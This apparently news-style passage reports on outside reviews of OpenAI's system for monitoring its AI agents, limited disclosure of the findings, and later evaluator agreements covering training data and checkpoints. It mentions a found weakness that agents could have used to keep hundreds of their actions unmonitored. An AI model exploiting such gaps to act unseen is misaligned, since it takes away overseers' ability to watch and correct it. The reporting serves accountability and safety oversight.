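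Reviewers can be given wider access without more of their findings being published. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a separate review of its monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its products, but they have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary on 22 October. This time the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

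OpenAI later signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that, depending on the assessment, the evaluators may see training data, source code and versions of a model saved during training. METR's two assessments concern alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. They could let outsiders see, before an agent does any harm, whether training is reinforcing behaviour like that of the research model.
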